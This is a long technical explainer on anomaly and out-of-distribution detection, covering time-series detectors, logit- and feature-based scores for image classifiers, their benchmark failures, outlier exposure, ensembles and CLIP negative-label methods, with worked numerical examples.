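When a context never occurred in training, such as a new customer, the detector has no direct evidence of what is normal for it. King and colleagues' autoencoder reserves a vector for unseen context values, but that vector stays at its random initialization unless some training rows use it. The detector also has no training errors for that context from which to set a threshold. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) proposes checking the context first. Its knowledge score measures how much the training data reduced a prediction's uncertainty, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the score is too low, the detector returns "unknown" instead of labeling the value normal or anomalous.

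An unfamiliar context may deserve attention, for example if a payment comes from a country where a bank has no customers. The explanations produced by *AD-MERCS* (2023), a detector based on decision trees, therefore distinguish an abnormal context from abnormal behaviour in a normal one.

### Time series

In a time series, the neighbouring values can serve as the context. A noon temperature of 3 °C may be normal for October but unusual between two days at 15 °C. Forecasting detectors predict each value from the preceding ones and use the prediction error as the anomaly score. Reconstruction detectors, such as autoencoders, reconstruct a window of values and use the error as the score.

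*MSAD* (Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasting and reconstruction methods are both particularly accurate for contextual anomalies. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) adds that the two may be sensitive to different anomalies. For example, when a series changes rapidly, a contextual anomaly may be harder to forecast than to reconstruct, and so produce a larger forecasting error.

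A detector that forecasts one value at a time can miss collective anomalies. If a sensor is stuck at 14.2 °C, a model that forecasts each day's temperature to be close to the previous day's predicts each repeated reading almost perfectly, even though the sequence is very unlikely. If the daily changes are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, a reading recorded to 0.1 °C repeats the previous one about 1.3% of the time, so four identical readings in a row occur in about one in 425,000 four-day sequences.

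A detector can find a value that is unusual only in its context by treating each window of consecutive values as one row of a table and applying anomaly detection methods for tabular data. The choice of columns still matters. A sensor stuck at 14.2 °C gives four identical readings, which are close to an ordinary window such as 14.0, 14.4, 14.1 and 14.3 °C. Adding the spread within the window as a column makes the stuck sensor obvious, because its spread is zero.

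The window must also suit the length of the anomaly, which varies widely. In the datasets that Boggia and colleagues used, labelled anomalies last an average of one time step for credit card fraud and 1,560 for a water treatment plant. Repeated anomalies also cause problems for neighbour-based methods, as they do in tabular data. Sylligardos and colleagues found that LOF did poorly on heart recordings with many similar anomalies, but well on a dataset whose anomalies differed from one another.

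In one study of more than 1,980 time series, no single detector was best on all of them. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to choose among 12 detectors for each series, and the best of these selectors were up to 2.3 times as accurate as the best single detector, but only when they had been trained on similar series. On series from new fields, choosing one detector was no better than averaging the scores of all 12. Combining several selected detectors performed about as well as the average and took much less time.

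## How can an image classifier's outputs and features reveal an out-of-distribution input?

Many OOD detectors for images compute an anomaly score from a trained classifier's logits or features, without retraining the classifier. They need no examples of OOD inputs, although some need the training images to learn what normal features look like.

### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest softmax probability. The table compares it with three other scores on two inputs to a three-class classifier. l_k is the logit of class k, and p_k is its softmax probability. The signs are set so that a higher score indicates a more unusual input.

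| Score | Formula | Logits (8, 2, 1) | Logits (4, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_k | −0.997 | −0.997 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k ln p_k | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Maximum logit | −max l_k | −8 | −4 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(l_k) | −8.0 | −4.0 |

The second input's logits are all 4 lower than the first's. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the first two scores are the same for both inputs. The maximum logit and the energy score depend on the overall level of the logits, so the second input is more unusual by those measures.

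Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same top probability to a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They explain the difference with the identity ln(max p_k) = max l_k + energy. In-distribution images tend to have a higher maximum logit but a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel in the softmax score. On CIFAR-10, switching from softmax to energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, though the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

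The energy score differs most from the maximum logit when several classes have high logits. Logits of (5, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) have the same maximum, but their energies are −5.0 and −6.1. The lower energy marks the second input as more normal, even though softmax gives each of its classes only 33%. The energy score therefore rates an image that resembles several known classes as familiar, despite its low softmax confidence.

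Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because adding the same number to all logits of an input changes its energy but not its cross-entropy loss. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) found that small starting weights and weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, made each feature's weights add up to almost zero across the classes. This kept the overall level of the logits stable in their network.

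In such a network, the logits of every input have nearly the same sum, so a pair like the one in the table could not occur. The energy then equals the average of ln p_k over all classes, plus a constant. The energy can still rank inputs differently from the softmax baseline, because it depends on how small the small probabilities are.

### Distances between features

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector, which dates from 2018, computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. For an image with features h, the anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

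min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes makes the matrix possible to estimate. With 1,024 features, it has 524,800 separate entries, while ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. Sharing the matrix assumes that the features of every class spread out in the same way.

*Mahalanobis++* shows that this assumption often fails because the length of the feature vector varies too much, both within and between classes. Suppose a class has its mean at (3, 0) and the covariance matrix is the identity, so the score is the squared Euclidean distance to the mean. An ID image with features (9, 0) scores 36, even though its feature vector points in the same direction as the mean, whereas an OOD image with features (0, 1), perpendicular to the mean, scores only 10 because its feature vector is short.

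The fix is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score. The two images then have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the class mean is (1, 0) and the covariance matrix is still the identity, the images score 0 and 2, which is the right order.

This change lowered the average FPR95 across 44 ImageNet classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9%. The original detector also accepted many plain black images and other simple synthetic inputs, because these often produce short features. For one network, the original detector failed on 10 of 17 such tests, and the normalised version failed on none. Normalisation did not help three of the 44 classifiers, two of which already had feature lengths close to what the bell curves predict.

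A different modification, the relative Mahalanobis score, targets near-OOD inputs. It fits one more bell curve to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that curve's centre from the original score. This curve is a rough model of images in general, so the resulting score resembles the density ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scores an input by the distance from its features to those of the k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The method does not assume that the features of each class are normally distributed, and they failed a statistical test for this. It first scales all feature vectors to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the score depends only on their directions.

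On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for the original Mahalanobis detector. But on the 44 ImageNet classifiers, nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%, worse than either version of Mahalanobis. Assuming that features follow a bell curve can evidently work better than assuming no shape, even if the curve fits imperfectly, at least once the features have the same length.

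### Combining features and logits

Some changes to the features do not affect the logits. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the features can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers altered images drastically while confining the change in the features to such directions. The altered images looked nothing like the training images, but the classifier remained confident.

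Distances between features can detect such changes, but a distance that ignores the classes also loses information. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why these scores do worse on photographs of plants, where a detector has to notice fine differences between species. ViM therefore combines the two sources in four steps:

1. It shifts the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no biases.
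2. It finds the main subspace, which consists of the D directions in which the shifted training features are largest. *In or Out?* (2023) uses D = 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features.
3. It measures the residual, the length of the part of the image's feature vector that lies outside this subspace.
4. It multiplies the residual by a constant α and adds the result to the logits as if it belonged to an extra class. The softmax probability of this class is the anomaly score.

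The constant α is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual. If these averages are 8 and 2, α is 4. Suppose two images have the same logits, (8, 2, 1), but residuals of 2 and 3. Multiplying the residuals by α gives extra logits of 8 and 12, so the ViM scores are 0.50 and 0.98. Any score based only on the original logits would be the same for both images. Ranking inputs by ViM is equivalent to ranking them by their energy plus α times their residual, which is larger when the features are unusual.

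### Clipping, pruning and scaling

A detector can also alter the features before computing the logits and the energy score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that OOD images often activate a few features very strongly, while ID images activate features more evenly. Their method, ReAct, therefore limits every feature to a maximum value, typically the 90th percentile of the features of ID images.

ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), instead removes the small features. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of ASH that sets an image's smaller features to zero and multiplies the others by exp(r), where r is the sum of all features divided by the sum of those it keeps. The paper's own method, SCALE, multiplies all the features by the same factor, without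 setting any to zero.

For example, suppose an ID image has features (1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6) and an OOD image has (3.2, 0, 0, 0). Suppose also that the predicted class has a weight of 2 for each feature and no bias, ReAct caps each feature at 1, and pruning removes the lower half of the features.

| Treatment | ID logit | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Clipping (ReAct) | 6.4 | 2.0 |
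| Pruning alone | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Pruning and scaling (ASH) | 20.5 | 17.4 |
| Scaling alone (SCALE) | 34.5 | 17.4 |

Clipping removes most of the OOD image's logit and leaves the ID image's unchanged. Pruning alone lowers the ID image's logit more than the OOD image's, because the ID image has more activation to remove. ASH works in this example only because r is 1.68 for the ID image and 1 for the OOD image, so the scaling more than makes up for the pruning. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where pruning alone lowered the AUROC and scaling alone raised it. If the biases are negligible, SCALE preserves the order of the classes and so does not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

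ReAct works best with moderate clipping. In a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the average FPR95 was 58% without clipping, 31% with clipping at the 90th percentile and 75% at the 65th, where clipping also removes much of the normal signal. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a user can avoid this loss by using ReAct only for detection and classifying the accepted images with the original features.

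These methods depend on a particular difference between ID and OOD features that some networks lack. ASH averaged an FPR95 of 90.7% across the 44 classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*, close to the 95% that random scores would give.

### Earlier layers

All these methods use features from just before the final layer. Earlier layers retain more of an image's texture and other details, which could also reveal an unusual input. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this by feeding each layer's features directly into the network's final classification step and computing a confidence score from the result.

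The last layer was usually the best single layer. Averaging the scores of three to six layers, always including the last, clearly helped CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can act as a classifier by comparing an image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Averaging reduced one CLIP model's FPR95 from 45.6% to 29.0% when ImageNet's classes were the known ones. It barely helped vision transformers trained on class labels, whose earlier layers gave nearly even probabilities for all classes. CLIP's layers held different information from one another but mostly agreed on the class.

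The method chooses its layers without OOD examples. It computes the scores of unlabelled ID images for each combination of layers and picks the combination whose scores are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. This criterion is only indirectly related to detection, since a score that was the same for every input would be perfectly concentrated but couldn't distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. The chosen combination can also make detection worse, as it did for another CLIP model, whose FPR95 on photographs of scenes rose from 37% to 46%.

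### The familiarity hypothesis

Logits can reveal an unknown object even though the classifier was never trained to recognise one. Dietterich and Guyer propose that they do so by reflecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They call this the familiarity hypothesis. For example, a cat-dog classifier learns features that respond to muzzles, whiskers and fur, and the logit for "dog" is high when enough dog features are active. An airplane activates few of the learned features, so both logits are low even if the classifier has no feature for wings.

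Their first piece of evidence is a count of active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. About 10 features had activations above 1 for images of the known classes, compared with about 6 for images of the other four classes.

They then tested whether the missing features belong to the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and blurred the object in each test image but not the background. A feature that weakens when the object is blurred must respond at least partly to the object. They also calculated how much each group of features lowered the maximum logit in 857 images of unknown objects, such as cats and cars, compared with known objects.

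In the image with the lowest maximum logit, features that respond to the object and count in favour of the predicted class accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that grow stronger when the object is blurred and count against the class accounted for 1.1, and the two remaining groups together for 0.2. Across all the images, the first group accounted for nearly all the variation from the four groups. The comparison leaves out features that blurring hardly changed, so it does not measure how much the background contributed.

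Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from unknown ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Training on additional classes should improve detection by producing more informative features.** Adding 80 classes to a classifier with 10 known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the 10 original logits.
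- **The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it considers only the features relevant to each class.** It did so on all five of their datasets, for example by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10.

The first result supports the hypothesis most directly. The second would also be expected if better features helped for some other reason. The third does not generalise, since even the original Mahalanobis detector had a lower average FPR95 (42.5%) than the maximum logit (49.0%) on the 44 ImageNet classifiers. Unknown objects also do not always have shorter feature vectors, as conflicting measurements in recent papers show. The hypothesis therefore explains well why logit scores work, but it is not a reason to prefer them to distances.

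It also explains several failures. A photograph of a dog next to an unknown animal has a high maximum logit because the dog supplies the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. A fox alone is also hard to detect, because it has the fur, muzzle and pointed ears of many dogs. A classifier tends to confuse a new class with a known one more confidently when the two are more alike, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

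### Features that the final layer suppresses

A fox may also have features that are unusual for a dog, but they can have little effect on the logit for "dog", because that logit is a weighted sum of features and many of the weights are close to zero. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this attenuation. The small weights help the classifier distinguish known classes, because features that matter for one class are often irrelevant to another. But they also suppress evidence that an input belongs to no known class.

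COSTARR compares an image with its predicted class using features from both before and after this suppression. It concatenates the feature vector F with a vector H, which contains each feature multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. It then computes the cosine similarity between this combined vector and its average over correctly classified training images of that class. It rescales the similarity and the maximum logit to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies them. The product is high for familiar images, so its negative can serve as an anomaly score.

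Suppose the class "dog" has weights (1, 0) and a typical dog has features (4, 0). A fox with features (4, 3) has the same logit, 4, because the second feature has zero weight. The combined vectors are (4, 0, 4, 0) for the dog and (4, 3, 4, 0) for the fox. The cosine is 1 for the dog and 0.88 for the fox, which gives rescaled similarities of 1 and 0.94.

Rabinowitz and colleagues show the same effect for one ImageNet class. The average logit was 8.96 for images of the class and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. They also tested five ImageNet classifiers on four sets of unknown images, using a measure that rewards labeling known images correctly and rejecting unknown ones. COSTARR did better than the maximum logit, the softmax baseline, SCALE and two other methods in all 20 combinations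 of classifier and image set.

The tests of the separate parts give weaker support to the claim that a detector needs both F and H. The table shows results on NINCO, a set of OOD images that researchers checked for ImageNet objects. Each score is the area under a curve that plots correct classification of known images against acceptance of unknown ones, so higher is better.

| Version | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
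|---|---|---|
| H only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| F only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| F and H, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

The original features alone achieve nearly the full result on both networks. The main benefit seems to come from using the features before the final layer suppresses them, as ViM and the distance-based detectors do.

### Features that the network never learned

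None of these methods can use a detail that the network does not encode. For example, a scratch on a metal part may leave the familiar features intact and activate no others. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, therefore look for novelty in the image itself. They use a B-cos network, whose entire computation for a given image reduces to one set of weights, with one weight per input value. Training encourages these weights to line up with the parts of the image that the network responds to. One minus the cosine between the weights and the image measures how much of the image the network leaves unexplained.

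They add this measure to an ordinary nearest-neighbour score. On photographs of defective manufactured products, the combination had an AUROC of 0.893, against 0.879 for the best other general-purpose detector in their comparison. PatchCore, which specialises in such defects and compares small patches of each image with patches of normal images, reached 0.991. The unexplained part of an image is thus a useful signal, but comparing images locally matters more for finding small defects. Their method also requires a B-cos network, so it cannot simply be added to an existing classifier.

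## Where do classifier-based detectors fail, and what improves them?

On ImageNet, detectors that use a trained classifier's features or logits do well on far-OOD images and much worse on near-OOD ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenOOD benchmark results for ReAct, the relative Mahalanobis score, SCALE and ASH. Their AUROCs are between 0.93 and 0.97 on the far-OOD sets, which include textures and photographs of plants, but between 0.80 and 0.82 on the near-OOD sets, whose classes resemble ImageNet's.

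### The ranking depends on the classifier

Researchers usually develop a detector on one standard classifier, often a ResNet-50 with its original training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. SCALE had the best average rank (5.15), followed by GRAM (6.54), which compares statistics of the features in many layers with those of the training images.

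SCALE and ReAct are at or near the top on the original training recipe but can be mediocre on others, because they rely on particular activation patterns that newer recipes change. For example, MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of two images, raise accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, making ID and OOD images harder to separate. GRAM lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed, and fDBD, which measures how far features are from the classifier's decision boundaries, lost 2.2.

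A more accurate classifier is not always a better basis for detection. Average AUROC rose with accuracy among models up to the original recipe's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38), but fell slightly among more accurate models (−0.08). The kind of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The match between detector and training recipe accounted for 21%, more than either the detector or the recipe alone.

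The best detector also depends on the classifier's architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested 21 detectors on 47 ImageNet classifiers and eight OOD sets. Mahalanobis++, which first scales feature vectors to equal length, was the best detector in 34% of the 376 pairs of classifier and OOD set, while the original Mahalanobis was best in 6%. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for three newer families of network (vision transformers, Swin and ConvNeXt), but fDBD was best for ResNet-50s. Krumpl and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++, so their ranking does not contradict this one.

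On smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, the best detector also changed with the distance of the OOD images. For convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit were among the best on near-OOD images, but detectors that use the geometry of the features did better on far-OOD images. Vision transformers did not show this change, and scores based on the error in reconstructing their features from a few main directions did well at every distance.

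Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict good detectors for a new classifier without any OOD images. They used eight measurements of how tightly its training features cluster by class to choose a shortlist. On ImageNet, the best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 21 than any fixed choice did, with an average gap of 1.05 against 4.64. But the shortlists contained about eight detectors, and random shortlists of the same size had a gap of only 1.25. A user would still need OOD images to find the best detector on the list.

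### New classes mixed with new styles

Some of the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results comes from how the test sets differ from ImageNet. A close-up of a striped surface belongs to no ImageNet class and also looks unlike a typical ImageNet photograph. A detector can reject it for its unfamiliar style alone, the weakness Ahmed and Courville pointed out in tests on CIFAR-10.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) separates changes in class from changes in image style. Its test images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet, and only from classes that do not overlap with the standard 1,000. On a ResNet-50, the maximum logit has an FPR95 of 54% on the Textures dataset and 80% on ImageNet-OOD. The difference may not be entirely due to style, since ImageNet-OOD's classes may also be more similar to the known ones.

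### A detector can answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier only on ID classes and then using it for OOD detection is fundamentally flawed, whatever the score. A distance between features measures whether an input leads to unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

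In a simple experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. But when they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A network can use fur or eyes to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so it doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A small network trained on cars and trucks failed in a similar way, labeling dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labeled real trucks.

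A three-class classifier is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also examined four ImageNet classifiers. For each OOD set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier fitted to the features of both ID and OOD images. A real detector has no access to the OOD images, so the oracle's AUROC on held-out images estimates the best AUROC any feature-based detector could achieve. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible.

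The estimate is not a strict limit, because the oracle is linear. Suppose a single feature is −1 or 1 for ID images and 0 for OOD images. No linear score separates the two groups, but the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. Most feature-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, are not linear.

The second source of error is the noise that features unhelpful for detection add to the distance. Suppose an OOD image differs from normal images by three standard deviations in one feature, while all other features are independent and follow the same bell curve for both groups. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

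| Number of features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, choosing the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a set of species photographs. A user therefore cannot tell which directions to keep without knowing what the OOD images will look like.

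### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Logit-based scores also have trouble separating ambiguous in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. A photograph of a dog next to a cat may come from the training distribution, yet a cat-dog classifier should be unsure about it. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and human annotators have recorded which labels apply to each. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these multi-class images than about other ImageNet images. The AUROC for distinguishing the multi-class images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

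Logit-based detectors can also mistake OOD images for in-distribution ones. On the "striped" images in Textures, all the logit-based scores performed close to chance because the classifiers were as confident on them as on ImageNet images. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, with thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the softmax baseline accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images (the FPR95), and the maximum logit, entropy and energy each accepted more than 60%.

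In *A Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Humblot-Renaux (2024) had found related evidence across 396 classifiers. Current detectors largely failed to tell misclassified ID images from OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues' results show that the problem is worse for some detectors than for others. The table gives AUROCs across their 56 models.

| Detector | Correctly classified ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correctly classified vs misclassified ID |
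|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The softmax baseline confuses many misclassified images with OOD ones, as Li and colleagues describe. GRAM's score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right, so it avoids this confusion but cannot detect mistakes on familiar images. A classifier-based detector can thus avoid confusing uncertain labels with unfamiliar inputs, though GRAM still depends on features the network learned for classification.

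### Outlier exposure

If the problem is that the network never trained on anything outside its classes, an obvious remedy is to show it some examples. Outlier Exposure trains the network to be unsure about a set of outliers. The loss adds a term to the usual cross-entropy:

average over ID images of −ln p_y(x) + α × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x′)

Here y is the correct class, K the number of classes, and α the weight of the new term. With two classes, an outlier that gets 95% "cat" and 5% "dog" contributes 1.52 before weighting. An even split gives the minimum, 0.69.

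The loss also determines what an ideal network would output. Let p(x) be the density of ID images, q(x) the density of the training outliers, and r = p(x) / (p(x) + αq(x)). The loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of r times its true probability among ID images, plus (1 − r)/K. As q(x)/p(x) rises, r falls, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma this ratio is the best possible score for detecting outliers of the kind used in training. Outlier Exposure therefore adds information about whether an input is ID, but only relative to the chosen outliers.

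Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, using images from 597 other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network's accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, such as corrupted images and images of the same classes from other collections.

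Li and colleagues attribute this to training the network to give uncertain predictions on a large and varied set of images. A blurred photo of a dog should still get the label "dog", but a network trained this way may no longer recognise it. The experiment covers one architecture and one outlier set, so the size of the loss may differ with others. Hein and colleagues' training on noise, for example, hardly changed the error on ordinary images.

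### An extra class for everything else

Another option is to label the outliers as an additional class, which removes one weakness of Outlier Exposure. If the original classes are dog and cat, an ideal network trained with Outlier Exposure gives each class a probability of 50% both for an outlier (r = 0) and for a familiar photograph of a dog next to a cat (r = 1). An ideal network with an extra class gives that class a probability of 1 − r, which is 100% for the outlier and 0% for the photograph.

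The extra class still represents only the outliers in the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Two kinds of outlier is a narrow selection, and a broader one can do much better, as Rashid and colleagues' extra class did with 300,000 miscellaneous images. The method is promising when someone can collect outliers like those expected in use. The developers of a food app can collect selfies, but Li and colleagues point out that in autonomous driving the unusual inputs differ each time.

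### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Ensembles need no outliers. They can separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction, using the identity

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement between members

Suppose two networks both give a photograph 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, and all of it comes from each network's own uncertainty, as expected for a photograph of both animals. If one network instead gives 100% "cat" and the other 100% "dog", the average is the same, but all the entropy comes from their disagreement, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Researchers call the uncertainty from disagreement epistemic uncertainty, and Bayesian methods estimate it with a probability distribution over the network's weights.

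Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty disappears as training data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. With unlimited ID data, they argue, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so the uncertainty is zero for every input. They demonstrate this with a Bayesian final layer that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed features. As they added training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary final layer.

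The argument is less convincing for a whole network, because flexible networks can agree on all ID inputs and still differ elsewhere, however much ID data there is. For example, more animals between 2 and 40 kg can determine a classifier's answers in that range but not at 200 kg. The experiment could not show this because only the final layer was uncertain. However, the members of an ensemble don't have to disagree on OOD inputs, as Ulmer and Cinà's analysis of extreme values also showed. If every member separates cats from trucks by their fur, all of them may call a dog a cat.

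### Larger pretrained encoders

A network trained on more varied images is more likely to have learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat. DINOv2 is a family of image encoders trained on a very large collection of images without class labels. The maximum logit had an FPR95 of 45% on ImageNet-OOD with the largest DINOv2 encoder, compared with 80% with a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining generally helps. But the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 0.95 with this DINOv2 encoder, and the best real detector scored well below the oracle.

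Pretraining can also make a test easier than it looks. In a comparison of 54 models, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, though their classification accuracy hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

The choice of detector still matters with a pretrained encoder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained only a final layer on each of two frozen encoders, a smaller DINOv2 model and a CLIP model. With DINOv2, Mahalanobis++ was among the best detectors of far-OOD images for three of four training sets. With CLIP, most of the best far-OOD detectors were other methods, including fDBD and scores based on reconstruction error.

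A pretrained encoder can also help train a smaller classifier. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on images from a single domain. This training compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain, so distances and logits barely change when the domain does. The paper proposes using a frozen DINOv2 encoder as a teacher and training the classifier to reproduce the part of the teacher's features that does not concern the classes.

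### Comparing an image with names

CLIP also encodes text, so a detector can compare an image with the names of the classes. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet to give matching images and captions similar vectors, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The simplest CLIP-based detector, MCM, applies softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names and uses the largest probability as its score.

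NegLabel adds "negative labels", words for things outside the known classes. It applies a temperature-scaled softmax to the similarities between the image and each label, known or negative. The anomaly score is one minus the total probability of the known classes.

For example, suppose a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.25 to "dog", 0.22 to "cat" and 0.30 to "fox", and the temperature is 0.01. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", "dog" gets a probability of 95%. Adding "fox" as a negative label reduces the combined probability of the known classes to 0.7%, so the anomaly score is 0.993. This detector differs from those in Li and colleagues' experiments because CLIP has learned about foxes, and the user's list only determines which classes count as known.

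Choosing the negative labels is difficult. NegLabel picks words that are dissimilar to the known class names from WordNet, a large dictionary database. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unfamiliar objects within an image, has a language model propose candidates and also discards those too close to a known class. Such a rule may discard "fox" because it resembles "dog", which could be one reason near-OOD detection remains hard.

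A long list of negative labels can also account for much of the total, even when no single one matches the image nearly as well as the correct label. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.22 to each of 2,000 negative labels. Together, the negative labels account for 40% of the total. NegLabel therefore divides them into random groups, a step that *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) also adopts. With 100 negative labels in each group, they account for only about 3% of the group's total.

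A word can also be far from every class name and still match an ID image. Xu and colleagues describe a triceratops photograph that CLIP matched more closely with "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, than with "triceratops". Their method, InterNeg, therefore compares candidate words with images. It averages the image vectors of 16 training images per class and keeps a word only if the word is further from each average than that class's name is.

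InterNeg also learns from test images. When an image looks clearly OOD, InterNeg constructs a matching text vector and adds it to the negative labels if the vector passes the same distance check. In the table, the known classes are ImageNet's. AdaNeg, an earlier method, also adapts during testing, by storing high-confidence images. ASH needs a classifier trained on ImageNet and is included for comparison.

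| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.601 | 79% | 0.848 | 69% |
| NegLabel | 0.752 | 69% | 0.949 | 24% |
| AdaNeg | 0.767 | 68% | 0.964 | 17% |
| InterNeg | 0.822 | 65% | 0.967 | 17% |
| ASH | 0.822 | not given | 0.961 | not given |

Negative labels work much better than class names alone. On near-OOD images, however, InterNeg only matches ASH in AUROC and still accepts 65% of the images as in-distribution.

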